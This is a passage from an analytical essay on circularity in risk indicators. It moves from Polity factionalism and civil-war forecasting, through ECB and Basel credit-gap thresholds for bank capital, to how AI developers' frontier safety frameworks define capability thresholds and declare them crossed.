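| Elected president | +5 | 8 (open competition, +3) | 5 |
| Unconstrained dictator | −5 | −9 (repressed competition, −4) | −5 |

Researchers often call countries with scores from −5 to 5, the middle range, anocracies. Both countries have now entered this range from opposite ends, although their rules for choosing and limiting a ruler have not changed. If violence led the coders to choose the factional category, violent countries will cluster in the middle of the scale. A version of the index for time-series research also gives a score of 0 to any country whose central government has collapsed, which happens mostly during internal wars.

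Polity scores describe the regime on 31 December, so a war that starts in March can affect the score for the same year. Using the previous year's score avoids this direct overlap, but political violence often begins before a conflict is large enough to count as a war. If 60 people die in clashes this year and 400 die next year, a common rule dates the war to next year, when deaths first pass 100, but the coder may already have recorded this year's clashes as factional competition in this year's score.

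### Vreeland's test

Vreeland removed the components that contain the factional category, which left a scale from −6 to +7 based only on how rulers take office and what limits them. On this scale, the relationship between middling regimes and civil war disappeared. He concluded that the original finding reflected a "less provocative" link between political violence and civil war, not an effect of political institutions.

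His result shows that the inverted U depended on the contested components, but not that those components measure only violence. Removing them also removes information about how parties and ethnic groups compete, just as taking troponin out of the HEART score removed information about the heart. Bitter but peaceful factional politics might still make war more likely, and a scale without a measure of competition can't detect that.

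### A forecasting model built on the factional category

The CIA-funded Political Instability Task Force did almost the opposite. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), Goldstone, Bates and colleagues dropped the 21-point scale but made factionalism a main part of their forecast. Their co-authors Ted Gurr and Monty Marshall had also helped create and maintain Polity.

They compared 117 outbreaks of instability with 351 stable cases from the same regions and years, using data from two years earlier. Their final model has four variables: regime type, infant mortality, armed conflict in at least four neighbouring countries, and state-led discrimination against a minority. Regime type has five categories, based on how the ruler takes office and how political groups compete. A partial democracy chooses its ruler through competitive elections, but either the elections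 or political participation falls short of a full democracy's.

The table gives the odds of each kind of event relative to the odds in a full autocracy, with the other variables held constant. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

| Regime type | Any instability | Civil war | Adverse regime change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial autocracy | 6.4 | 7.0 | 17.3 |
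| Partial democracy, factional | 36.9 | 28.5 | 157 |
| Partial democracy, not factional | 6.2 | 2.7* | 13.2 |
| Full democracy | 2.7* | 1.7* | 3.5* |

*Not statistically significant.

Among partial democracies, the factional ones account for most of the extra risk of civil war. This fits Vreeland's criticism, but we would also expect it if factional politics really were dangerous. The high figure for partial autocracies doesn't settle the matter either, because the researchers separated factional from non-factional competition only among partial democracies.

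The model correctly classified about 80% of the outbreaks and 82% of the stable cases. The stable cases were somewhat easy to classify because the researchers required four more years of stability after each reading, much as the developers of the hypotension alarm chose their non-events from long calm stretches. But a broader test on almost every eligible country between 1995 and 2004 gave similar figures. The fifth of country-years with the highest estimated risk included 18 of the 21 that preceded an outbreak, along with 233 false alarms. About 7% of alarms were therefore correct, compared with a base rate of 1.7%.

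### A regime change defined by the same scale

The adverse regime changes in the last column are circular in a second way, because Polity also helps to define the event. The main criterion is a fall of at least six points on the Polity scale within three years. A dictatorship at −9 has only one point left to lose, so it can't meet this criterion, though it can still enter the list if the state collapses or a radical revolution overthrows the government. Any other type of regime therefore looks riskier by comparison.

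The effect is clearest in a rival model that Goldstone and colleagues tested on their own data, using variables from earlier work by Fearon and Laitin. The model compares anocracies and democracies with countries scoring below −5, none of which can fall by six points. The odds of an adverse regime change were about 50 times as high for anocracies and 22 times as high for democracies. A reader could wrongly conclude from these ratios that democracy is extremely fragile.

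Full democracies have plenty of room to fall, so comparing factional partial democracies with them instead of with full autocracies avoids this problem. The odds are then about 45 times as high (157 divided by 3.5), so the limit at the bottom of the scale explains some of the 157, but far from all of it.

The rival model also covers civil war, whose definition doesn't involve Polity. At a two-year horizon, anocracies had 2.2 times the odds of civil war of the most autocratic countries, a difference that was not statistically significant, while democracies had 3.3 times the odds. So the inverted U was missing from these data even though the score still included the factional category. With 64 civil wars in the comparison, this is weak evidence against the pattern in general, but it suggests that the middle of the scale is a poor long-range warning.

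### The defence of factionalism

Goldstone and colleagues answered Vreeland by adding separate measures of civil violence and protest to their model. They reasoned that if the factional category were only a substitute for violence, its estimated effect should shrink once the model included violence directly. The odds ratios for regime type and the model's accuracy hardly changed. They concluded that the category identifies polarized relations among political elites in partly democratic countries, and that this polarization, more than violence, precedes instability.

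This is a reasonable test, and it counts against the simplest version of the criticism, but it is only as good as the added measures. If the coders knew of intimidation or local clashes that the other dataset missed, the factional category would still carry information about violence after the adjustment.

A second piece of evidence is that the model still classified about 75% of cases correctly when it used readings from four years before an outbreak instead of two. Accuracy should fall faster than this if the category mainly records the opening clashes of a war, because most wars aren't preceded by four years of such clashes.

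Coders' knowledge of later events can still influence the scores, and neither the violence measures nor a longer horizon would remove that influence. Polity's compilers say that a regime's general traits become clear only over several years. They therefore treat new codes as tentative for up to five years and smooth historical scores so that a regime usually keeps the same values throughout. A coder who knows that a government collapsed in its fifth year may find signs of factionalism in its first.

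The later revision of Polity may have increased this risk. According to the Center for Systemic Peace's *Research and Development*, the centre began the revision in 2006 to confirm the task force's finding about factionalism. The centre also notes that the completed country reviews mainly cover countries with a factional period. A careful review can correct mistakes, and the compilers say this one increased their confidence in the category, but they knew which countries had broken down and which result they were checking. A stronger check would give reviewers only the evidence available in each year and include a comparable number of countries without factional periods.

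Marshall and Cole, in *Societal-System Analytics and the Problem of Factionalism in Emerging (and Declining) Democracies*, report from the revised data that nearly two-thirds of factional periods led to instability. Their definition of factionalism includes the code for a total or near-total collapse of central authority, and their definition of instability includes the same collapse. A state failure can therefore count as both the warning and the event, which makes the two-thirds figure a poor estimate of how well factionalism predicts instability. Their wider argument, that deep social divisions tend to persist under repression and surface when it weakens, doesn't depend on this overlap.

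### Testing the pattern with V-Dem

Researchers can study the question without Polity's factional category by using data from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem). The project collects ratings from about 2,500 country experts on many separate features of government, so elections, free speech and other features can be tested individually. Krishnarajan, Møller and colleagues (2016) did this in *Democracy, Democratization, and Civil War*. They found that liberal aspects of democracy, such as freedom of speech and assembly, produced the inverted U, while the relationship for clean elections was a roughly straight line, with cleaner elections linked to a lower risk of civil war.

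This partly agrees with Vreeland. Elections are close to what remained in his reduced index, and neither measure shows a higher risk at middling scores. Freedom of speech and assembly are closer to the political competition that he removed. The V-Dem result suggests a link between partial freedom in that area and conflict, even without a category that mentions civil war. One possibility is that partial freedom lets opponents organize without giving them a peaceful route to power. Another is that governments restrict protest and the press when they expect a rebellion, in which case the middling score reflects an early response to the conflict.

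V-Dem's clean elections index still includes expert ratings of government intimidation and other violence around elections, which may account for some of the falling line. Krishnarajan and colleagues found several different patterns among the index's individual items, so the overall line shouldn't be read as the effect of honest vote-counting alone. The experts also know their countries' histories, which could bias their ratings. V-Dem's statistical model adjusts for differences between raters, but such a model can't correct a bias they all share.

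More recent work supports the view that regime data contain real information about conflict. *Unraveling 20th-century political regime dynamics using the physics of diffusion* (2024) uses V-Dem's election variables to build a map in which countries with similar institutions lie close together. The map was built without conflict data, yet the propensity for civil war varies across it. This variation therefore can't result from fitting the map to the wars, but it could still reflect what V-Dem's experts knew about the wars when they coded the variables.

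### Weights fitted to past crises

An outcome can also enter an indicator through a formula. The European Central Bank's cyclical systemic risk indicator is a good example because Detken, Fahr and Lang (2018), in *Predicting the likelihood and severity of financial crises over the medium term*, describe openly how they used past crises to build it. Its domestic part combines six measures:

- two-year change in bank credit relative to GDP (36% of the weight)
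- current account balance relative to GDP (20%)
- three-year change in house prices relative to income (17%)
- three-year growth in share prices after inflation (17%)
- two-year change in the share of income that goes to debt payments (5%)
- two-year growth in total credit after inflation (5%)

The researchers put each measure on a common scale by subtracting its median and dividing by its standard deviation. They then marked each quarter from 12 to 5 quarters before a domestic crisis as 1 and all other quarters as 0. They used a linear regression to find the combination of the six measures that best matched these ones and zeros, and rescaled the coefficients into weights that add up to 100%. Any delay in the crisis dates, such as from dating a crisis by its rescue, would also affect the weights.

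On the data used to choose its weights, the domestic indicator had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.84 for its best single component. Some gain was inevitable, because the regression could have given that component all the weight. Overfitting may account for more of it, because crises are few. If an outcome is regressed on six unrelated random measures using 61 independent observations, the measures will on average explain 10% of its variation, a correlation of roughly 0.3, even though the expected correlation on new data is zero.

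For this reason, the researchers also simulated forecasting from 2000 onward. They scored each indicator by relative usefulness, which measures how much better a policymaker would do by following the indicator than by ignoring it. When missed crises and false alarms matter equally, the most common version of this score is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. The domestic indicator scored 0.52, which would correspond, for example, to a sensitivity and specificity of 76% each. Bank credit alone scored 0.38.

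This is encouraging, provided each simulated forecast used weights estimated only from earlier data. Even then, the test has two weaknesses. The researchers chose the six measures partly for their performance across the full period from 1970 to 2016, so their choice already drew on the crises in the test. Most of the European crises after 2000 were also part of the global financial crisis, so correct forecasts in several countries are closer to one success than to several independent ones.

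Detken and colleagues also report that high values of the full indicator, which adds risks from abroad, precede large declines in GDP growth by three to four years. This is a more independent check because the weights were not fitted to GDP. It is still not fully independent, because the crises that determined the weights also caused deep recessions.

### Why held-out data can't repair the coding

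Fitted weights and contaminated codes both put the outcome into the indicator, but holding back some of the data fixes only the weights, because a researcher can re-estimate them without the held-out crises. The coders' knowledge of history has already influenced the codes for every year in the dataset, including the years held back.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 country-years precede a civil war and that factional politics has no effect on the risk. Coders without hindsight would mark 20% of both the pre-war years and the other years as factional, or 10 of the 50 and 190 of the 950, which gives an odds ratio of 1. If hindsight leads them to mark 20 of the remaining 40 pre-war years as well, the odds ratio rises to 6. A written rule that counts early fighting as factionalism would produce the same numbers if small clashes were already visible in those 20 extra years.

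| Reason the indicator seems to work | Data used for fitting | Held-out past data | Live forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights fitted to six useless measures (correlation) | about 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Coders know the outcome (odds ratio) | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Coding rule includes early fighting (odds ratio) | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The task force's test on 1995–2004 belongs in the middle column. Goldstone and colleagues re-estimated the coefficients each year from earlier data, as an analyst at the time would have had to. Removing hindsight from the codes would also have required using each year's Polity codes as they stood before any later revision.

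Live forecasts would reveal whether coders had relied on hindsight, but they would not reveal a coding rule that counts early fighting, because clashes are visible when they happen and tend to precede wars. Such a forecast is valid, like predicting a flood from a river that is already high, but it would be a mistake to attribute its accuracy to political institutions. Goldstone and colleagues found their result hopeful partly because governments can reform institutions more easily than they can change national income or mountainous terrain. If the factional category predicts war mainly because it records early violence, those reforms could leave the risk of war unchanged even though the forecasts are accurate.

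## How circularity misplaces the threshold for action

Regulators often set a fixed threshold for an indicator and act, or at least discuss acting, when the indicator crosses it. They usually choose the threshold by comparing past readings with a list of past events. If the definition of those events is circular, regulators can set the threshold at the wrong level or on the wrong indicator.

### How researchers choose a threshold

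The signals approach to currency crises, described earlier, picks the threshold with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio, (1 − specificity)/sensitivity.

Detken, Weeken and colleagues (2014) point out in *Operationalising the countercyclical capital buffer*, a study for the European Systemic Risk Board, that this ratio is often lowest at a very high threshold, which gives hardly any alarms, false or correct. Borio and Drehmann dealt with this by considering only thresholds that catch at least two-thirds of crises.

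Alessi and Detken (2009), in *'Real Time' Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles*, instead weigh the two kinds of error against each other in a loss function:

L = θ × *c*/(*a* + *c*) + (1 − θ) × *b*/(*b* + *d*)

The letters count the same four groups as in the troponin example. The first fraction is the share of events without an alarm, and the second is the share of quiet periods with a false alarm. The weight θ, between 0 and 1, is higher for a policymaker who worries more about missing an event. The best threshold minimizes the loss.

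A policymaker can also ignore the indicator. Never acting misses every event and costs θ, while always acting costs 1 − θ. Alessi and Detken define usefulness as the improvement on the cheaper of these two options:

usefulness = min(θ, 1 − θ) − L

With equal weights, this is half of sensitivity plus specificity minus one, so a perfect indicator scores 0.5. (The relative usefulness in the previous section divides this figure by its maximum.)

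The choice of θ depends on how bad policymakers think it is to miss a crisis compared with raising a false alarm. Alessi and Detken wrote in January 2009 that central bankers probably had a θ below 0.5, because they could still cut interest rates after a missed bust but the public would blame them for spoiling a boom if the alarm was false. After the financial crisis, Detken and colleagues assumed that policymakers were at least as worried about missing a crisis as about a false alarm. When policymakers weight the two errors very unequally, even a good indicator adds little. At θ = 0.2, the best of the 89 indicators that Alessi and Detken tested had a usefulness of 0.03.

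Economists disagree about whether the loss should also depend on how rare events are. In 1,000 months with 50 events, missing one event adds as much to the loss above as 19 false alarms do. In *On policymakers' loss function and the evaluation of early warning systems*, Sarlin proposed a version that accounts for the frequency of events. Alessi and Detken (2014) replied in *On policymakers' loss functions and the evaluation of early warning systems* that this version is hard to use because small changes in the preference parameter can change the result.

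### An alarm that works only for the recorded event

In the invented index used earlier, an event is a month in which (X + Z)/√2 exceeds 1.645, and the indicator X carries no information about Z. An alarm set to sound when X exceeds 1.645 sounds in 5% of months. A recorded event follows about 34% of these alarms one month later, almost seven times the base rate of 5%. If the harm depends on Z alone and occurs when Z exceeds 1.645, it follows 5% of alarms, the same rate as expected by chance.

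The table shows three possible thresholds at the same one-month horizon, with equal weights for usefulness.

| Alarm if X exceeds | Recorded events caught | False-alarm rate | Noise-to-signal ratio | Usefulness | Alarms followed by a recorded event | Alarms followed by the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 81% | 25% | 0.31 | 0.28 | 15% | 5% |
| 1.645 | 34% | 3.5% | 0.10 | 0.15 | 34% | 5% |
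| 2.5 | 7% | 0.3% | 0.04 | 0.03 | 57% | 5% |

The threshold with the lowest loss is 0.59. Of the three thresholds, 2.5 has the best noise-to-signal ratio, and the ratio would keep improving at higher values. But usefulness measured against the harm is zero at every threshold, so a policymaker with equal weights would do just as well ignoring X.

The example also illustrates the dispute about rarity. If a missed event and a false alarm counted equally, the best threshold would be about 2.6. It would fall to 0.59 if a missed event counted 19 times as much as a false alarm (θ = 0.95), and to −0.23 if it counted 99 times as much (θ = 0.99). Lowering the threshold from 0.59 to −0.23 would raise the share of months with an alarm from 28% to 59%.

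A circular list of events can also lead researchers to reject a better indicator. Suppose another indicator, Y, has a correlation of 0.6 with next month's Z and none with X. If its alarm also goes off in 5% of months, the harm follows 31% of its alarms, but a recorded event follows only 20%. Researchers who ranked the two indicators by how often a recorded event follows an alarm would choose X, at 34%, and discard Y, the only one that warns of the harm.

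Alessi and Detken found an example of this in their data on 18 rich countries. They defined a boom as at least three quarters in which an index of share and property prices was more than 1.75 standard deviations above its trend. They classed a boom as costly if GDP growth over the following three years fell at least three percentage points short of its potential. For booms that were not costly, the five best predictors on average across the countries were all versions of the price index that defined a boom. This did not surprise them, because a high price index tends to come before an even higher one.

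For costly booms, the best predictor at the same weighting was global private credit relative to its trend. This suggests that credit contained information about the damage that was not already in the definition of a boom. However, the comparison rests on only 24 costly and 10 low-cost booms, and some versions of the price index still ranked among the top five predictors of costly booms when the two types of error had equal weight.

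Circularity also leads to overconfidence. A regulator who takes the 34% as the chance of harm may accept an expensive precaution that would not be worth its cost if the chance were 5%.

The alarm may also come too late to be useful. The overlap between X and the index is strongest just before the event, so X is above 1.645 one month before 34% of recorded events but twelve months before only 10%. If a precaution takes a year to put in place, the alarm will usually leave too little time. Defining the event by the official response causes a different delay. If a bank rescue comes three years after the losses, an alarm tuned to go off two years before the rescue will go off a year after the losses.

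### Relabelling events moves the threshold

Relabeling a few periods can move the best threshold a long way. The next invented example has 1,000 quarters, 100 of which come before an event.

| Indicator reading | Quarters before an event | Other quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | 28 | 540 |
| 2 to 6 | 21 | 207 |
| 6 to 10 | 11 | 90 |
| Above 10 | 40 | 63 |

Suppose a panel reviews the quiet quarters and decides that 20 of them were dangerous enough to count as coming before an event. The table gives the usefulness of three thresholds, with equal weights, before and after this decision.

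| Alarm threshold | Original labels | 20 quarters at 2 to 6 relabelled | 20 quarters above 10 relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.160 | **0.190** | 0.190 |
| 6 | **0.170** | 0.126 | 0.220 |
| 10 | 0.165 | 0.131 | **0.226** |

The best threshold is 6 with the original labels. It falls to 2 if the panel relabels quarters with moderate readings and rises to 10 if the panel relabels quarters with very high ones. The alarm would be on 43% of the time at a threshold of 2 and 10% of the time at a threshold of 10. As with troponin, either relabelling also makes the indicator look better.

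An alarm is worth having at readings that are more typical of quarters before events than of other quarters, so the threshold moves when relabelling changes which readings are typical. Relabelling quarters with moderate readings as pre-event quarters makes moderate readings more typical of pre-event quarters. Relabelling quarters with very high readings makes moderate readings less typical, because they then make up a smaller share of pre-event quarters.

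### A buffer that rises with credit

The countercyclical capital buffer is a real rule with a threshold of this kind. A bank's capital is the funding it gets from its owners, and it absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose money. After the global financial crisis, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, agreed that banks should hold extra capital when credit grows excessively. Regulators can release this buffer in bad times so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending.

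The main guide to the buffer is the credit-to-GDP gap, which is the ratio of credit to GDP minus its long-term trend. Credit here includes all borrowing by households and non-financial companies, not only from banks. A statistical filter estimates the trend each quarter from the data up to that point, and the trend adjusts slowly. If credit is 150% of GDP and the trend is 144%, the gap is 6 percentage points.

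Detken and colleagues set out how the Basel guide converts the gap into a buffer. The buffer is zero if the gap is 2 or less. Between 2 and 10, it is

buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2)/8

and above 10 it stays at 2.5%. The percentages refer to risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. A gap of 6 therefore gives a buffer of 1.25%.

The Basel Committee chose the two thresholds using noise-to-signal ratios and some practical criteria. Banks have a year to raise the capital, so the gap should pass the lower threshold at least two or three years before a crisis. That threshold should also be high enough that banks need no extra capital in normal times. The upper threshold should be low enough for the buffer to reach its maximum before a major crisis.

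### The evidence for the thresholds

Detken and colleagues tested the gap on the 28 countries then in the European Union, using data from 1970 to 2012 where available. They counted an alarm as correct if it was active 20 to 4 quarters before a crisis. They left out the crises and the three quarters before each one, when a warning would come too late to build the buffer.

The gap had an AUROC of 0.79. With equal weights, the best threshold was 2.7, at which the alarm was on in 86% of the quarters before crises and 39% of other quarters. Its usefulness was 0.24. When the researchers varied θ from 0.5 to 0.7, the best threshold ranged from 3.2 down to 1.3, which includes the Basel value of 2.

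These figures alone can't rule out circularity, since the useless X in the invented example scored 0.28. But it is reassuring that the gap did better than chance in every quarter from five years before a crisis onward, which we wouldn't expect if it mostly detected crises that had already begun. Also, the original definition of a crisis used bank runs, losses, closures and public intervention, not credit.

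The support for the upper threshold is weaker. With a threshold of 10, the buffer would not have reached its maximum before 12 of the 33 crises in the study, though most of these were early ones with less reliable trends. In 18 countries, the gap rose above 10 when no crisis was near. The signalling method tests only whether the gap has crossed a threshold, so it doesn't show that a gap of 8 calls for a larger buffer than a gap of 4. Detken and colleagues call the conversion from gap to buffer size "ad hoc", but kept the upper threshold for simplicity and consistency between countries.

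They also describe a way to set the buffer without relying on a list of crises. It starts with banks' loan losses in the two years after GDP peaked, using data from 2007 to 2011. The fall in GDP explained more than 80% of the differences in losses between countries, and the size of the earlier credit gap explained about 40% of what was left. The resulting buffer would stay at zero until the gap reached 4 and would reach 2.5% at a gap of 20. These gaps are measured relative to each country's level of credit and use a faster-moving trend, so they can't be compared directly with the Basel values. The estimate also comes from a single period of crisis, but it is based on loan losses, which are close to the harm the buffer is meant to absorb.

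### Crises that never happened

The list of crises in the European study includes some that never happened. The researchers began with a database compiled by European central banks, then asked the members of their expert group to amend it in three ways:

- remove crises that were not systemic
- remove systemic crises that had no link to a domestic credit or financial cycle
- add "would-be" crises, meaning periods when domestic credit or financial developments could well have caused a systemic crisis if policy or an outside event had not dampened the cycle

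They did this to match the list to the purpose of the buffer. A buffer that responds to domestic credit can't be expected to rise before a crisis that comes from abroad. It would also be unfair to count a warning as false if the danger was real and the government dealt with it in time.

Counting would-be crises as events makes the definition endogenous. To decide whether a quiet period was a would-be crisis, an expert has to judge whether the credit cycle had become dangerous, and rapid credit growth is the obvious evidence. The same growth raises the credit-to-GDP gap, so quiet periods with a large gap are more likely to be counted as events. Removing crises without a credit boom has a similar effect, because it excludes events that the gap would probably have missed.

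Three of the 33 episodes were would-be crises: the Netherlands in 2002, Portugal in 1999 and one in Bulgaria. The gap's scores are based on 362 quarters before crises. The Bulgarian episode accounts for at most 2 of them because the country's data start late. The other two account for up to 34, or about 9%.

The published figures for each country allow a rough estimate of the results without the would-be crises. In Portugal, the gap was above 2.7 in every pre-crisis quarter, so dropping the 1999 episode would remove 17 correct alarms. In the Netherlands, it was above 2.7 in only 45% of those quarters, which suggests that the experts did not simply pick periods with a large gap. If both episodes counted as normal times, the gap's sensitivity at this threshold would be about 85% to 90%, compared with the reported 86%, and its false-alarm rate would be about 39% to 41%. The would-be crises therefore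 made little difference to the gap's score at 2.7, although removing them might shift the best threshold somewhat.

The crises that the experts removed may matter more. Detken and colleagues cite earlier research that found the gap a relatively poor predictor of the global financial crisis in Belgium and Austria, but their own list includes no crisis in either country. If the list had included one crisis in each country and the gap had missed every quarter before them, its sensitivity would have been 79%. The true effect of including them is probably smaller, because the Belgian gap was above 2.7 in 84% of the quarters tested.

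The published accuracy is best read as a measure of how well the gap predicts only those banking crises that experts associate with domestic credit. That measure makes sense for setting this buffer, but a finance minister who wants to know the chance of any banking crisis should expect the gap to be less accurate.

### When acting on the alarm prevents the event

All the data in the European study come from before the EU introduced the buffer in 2014. Once regulators act on an alarm, the record becomes harder to interpret, because a correct alarm looks like a false one if the extra capital prevents the crisis. Alessi and Detken note that a central banker who successfully restrains a boom may face criticism for setting interest rates too high, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

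Suppose that 100 of 1,000 periods are dangerous, meaning they will end in a crisis unless someone acts. An alarm goes off in 80 of the dangerous periods and in 90 of the 900 safe ones. The first row of the table shows the alarm's true accuracy. In the second row, regulators act on every alarm and prevent half of the 80 crises that would have followed. In the third row, they also record every alarm without a crisis as a crisis that would have happened if they hadn't acted.

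| | Alarms followed by an event | Events preceded by an alarm | False-alarm rate | Usefulness (equal weights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts | 47% | 80% | 10% | 0.35 |
| Action prevents half | 24% | 67% | 14% | 0.26 |
| Quiet alarms recoded as events | 100% | 89% | 0% | 0.45 |

Successful action makes the alarm look less accurate than it is. If action prevented every crisis the alarm warned of, every alarm would be recorded as false, and regulators might abandon a system that was working.

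Recoding every alarm that no crisis followed as a crisis averted is no solution, because every alarm then counts as correct. Regulators could choose a threshold at random, act whenever the indicator crossed it, and never record a false alarm. Any rule that requires action on a warning has this problem, whether the action is raising bank capital or pausing work on an AI model.

Experts can try to avoid both errors by judging each case separately, as they did for the European study. But they need evidence other than the alarm, and the indicator's readings will usually be part of why they suspect a crisis was close.

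Prevention can also distort a threshold when researchers re-estimate it from new data. In the earlier example with 1,000 quarters, suppose buffers are largest when the indicator reads above 10, and they prevent the events that would have followed 30 of the 40 pre-event quarters in that range. Those 30 quarters now count as quiet. The best threshold falls from 6 to 2, and its usefulness is only 0.09, because the most dangerous readings now look fairly safe. Someone who relied on these results might relax the buffer at the readings where it had worked best.

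The size of the problem depends on how much the buffer can prevent. Detken and colleagues describe simulations by Behn and others that allow for the effect of higher capital on the economy. In these simulations, raising the buffer by 1.25 percentage points before the global financial crisis would have substantially reduced the predicted probability of a banking crisis. That probability comes from a model, so the result doesn't show that the increase would have prevented an actual crisis.

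It also depends on whether regulators follow the guide. EU law requires national authorities to calculate it, but they treat the result as a starting point and combine it with other indicators and their own judgement. Detken and colleagues recommend using a breach of the threshold to start a discussion. They had good reason not to make the rule automatic, because they calculated that Ireland's gap would have been positive continuously for more than 20 years. Their study came out six months after the EU rules took effect, so it can't show how closely authorities have followed the guide since then.

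If regulators can choose whether to act on an alarm, it could be easier to evaluate, since they could compare the alarms they acted on with the ones they ignored. But they would presumably ignore the alarms that worried them least. Crises might then be rare after ignored alarms even if, without action, they would have followed the others, and the comparison would underestimate both the alarm's accuracy and the benefit of acting on it.

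## AI capability thresholds and the tests that declare them crossed

Unlike the Basel Committee, which could compare its thresholds with a list of past banking crises, AI developers have no list of past cases of the disasters that worry them most, such as a biological attack planned with a chatbot's help. They have therefore described in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous, and test new models for signs of them. The recorded event is usually the developer's own declaration that a model has reached the described level. Because the developer bases that declaration largely on the tests, the two will tend to agree even if neither tracks the danger.

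### From threat scenario to safeguard

Developers set out these rules in documents called frontier safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A typical framework has four parts, which are easiest to follow with an example from biology:

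- The threat scenario describes how the harm could come about. For example, a few people with undergraduate science training use a model to make a known pathogen and release it.
- The capability threshold describes how much help a model would have to give before this became a serious worry.
- The warning tests look for that ability with exam-style questions, laboratory troubleshooting problems or simulated tasks. An alert level is a result at which the developer investigates further or acts.
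- The response consists of safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and better protection against theft of the model. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer may pause.

In the terms used for banks and blood tests, the test result is the indicator, the alert level is the alarm threshold, the declared crossing is the recorded event, and the attack is the harm.

Some developers keep the alert level well apart from the capability threshold. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert level for a cyberattack threshold but not the threshold itself. The company responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. Such an alert is a real forecast, because the crossing might not follow. But it can be scored fairly only if the developer judges the crossing by something other than a higher mark on the same tests.

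### The wording of the triggers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. The company was considering another update to preserve human control over AI development, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a November TechCrunch story.

OpenAI published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. All Global News' *OpenAI May Loosen AI Safeguards Amidst Competition* quotes the framework's general definitions of its two levels, High and Critical. Google DeepMind published the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025.

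| Framework | A model crosses the threshold if it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use chemical or biological weapons | Filters, access controls, searches for ways around the filters, and security controls |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits their development | Protections at least as strong, covering more uses |
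| OpenAI, High | could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm" | Sufficient safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | could "introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm" | Sufficient safeguards during development as well |
| Google DeepMind, critical capability level | may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody takes measures against it | A review of the safety argument before release |

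OpenAI defines its High and Critical levels more specifically for each field. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 provided. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a high-level goal.

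Words like "significantly" and "meaningful" set no numerical cutoff. Partly because of such language, Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. An economist can check whether an index exceeded its mean by three standard deviations, but two people with the same test results could reasonably disagree about whether a model's help is "significant". Whoever interprets the results therefore partly decides what counts as crossing the threshold.

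Anthropic acknowledges that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It also accepts that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and would prefer third parties to judge the arguments.

A threshold can also fail to match the harm without being circular. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, calls the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and the Critical one extremely high. The High threshold requires automation, but the critique points out that AI could make human attackers far more effective before it automated their work.

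The thresholds also change. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its novel-weapons threshold to more closely match the threat it had in mind, a change discussed in its *Risk Report* (2026). Correcting a badly worded threshold is sensible, but the people revising it have usually seen how current models score. That knowledge can influence where they set the threshold even if they act in good faith, just as knowing which wars had happened could influence the coders who revised Polity.

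### What happens when the test decides

In this invented example, developers test 200 models, 10 of which have a dangerous ability. The warning test flags 8 of those 10 and 22 of the 190 harmless models. The second column of figures shows the test's apparent accuracy if developers record every flagged model as having crossed the threshold. The last column shows its apparent accuracy if they examine each flagged model thoroughly and always reach the right answer, but never recheck the models that the test cleared.

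| | True accuracy | Every flagged model counts as crossed | Only flagged models get a second look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossings recorded | 10 | 30 | 8 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Specificity | 88.4% | 100% | 88.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 27% | 100% | 27% |

Under the first rule, even a useless test would get a perfect score. The same would happen if regulators recorded every alarm without a crisis as a crisis averted.

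The second rule is much better because it gives an accurate positive predictive value. But the calculated sensitivity is still 100%, because the two dangerous models that the test missed never enter the record. The hypothetical developers could find out how often their alarms were false, but not how often the test failed to flag a dangerous model.

Circularity is not a problem when a test demonstrates the ability directly. If a threshold concerns finding unknown flaws in well-defended software, and a model finds some that the software's makers then confirm, the test has measured the capability and no prediction is needed. Whether criminals would use the model for attacks is a separate question. Direct tests are rare in biology because nobody can ethically ask a novice to build a biological weapon, so developers have to infer the ability from answers to questions and performance on harmless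 tasks.

In October 2024, Anthropic moved from relying on tests and pass marks fixed in advance to requiring an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. The company argued that predefined tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. Under this approach, other evidence can count, so declaring a threshold crossed depends less on any single test. A model can also trigger stronger safeguards merely because nobody can show that it is safe enough.

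### ChatGPT agent and the precautionary rating

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that multiple companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 after testing could not rule out that the models might meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic did so in May with Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI in July with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer.

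OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry, which it described as a precaution. The threshold is defined by whether a system can meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and OpenAI said at the time that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could. The evidence came from pre-release tests of what the system could answer and plan. These tests did not measure what novices could do in a laboratory with its help, so they provided no outcome to check the warning against.

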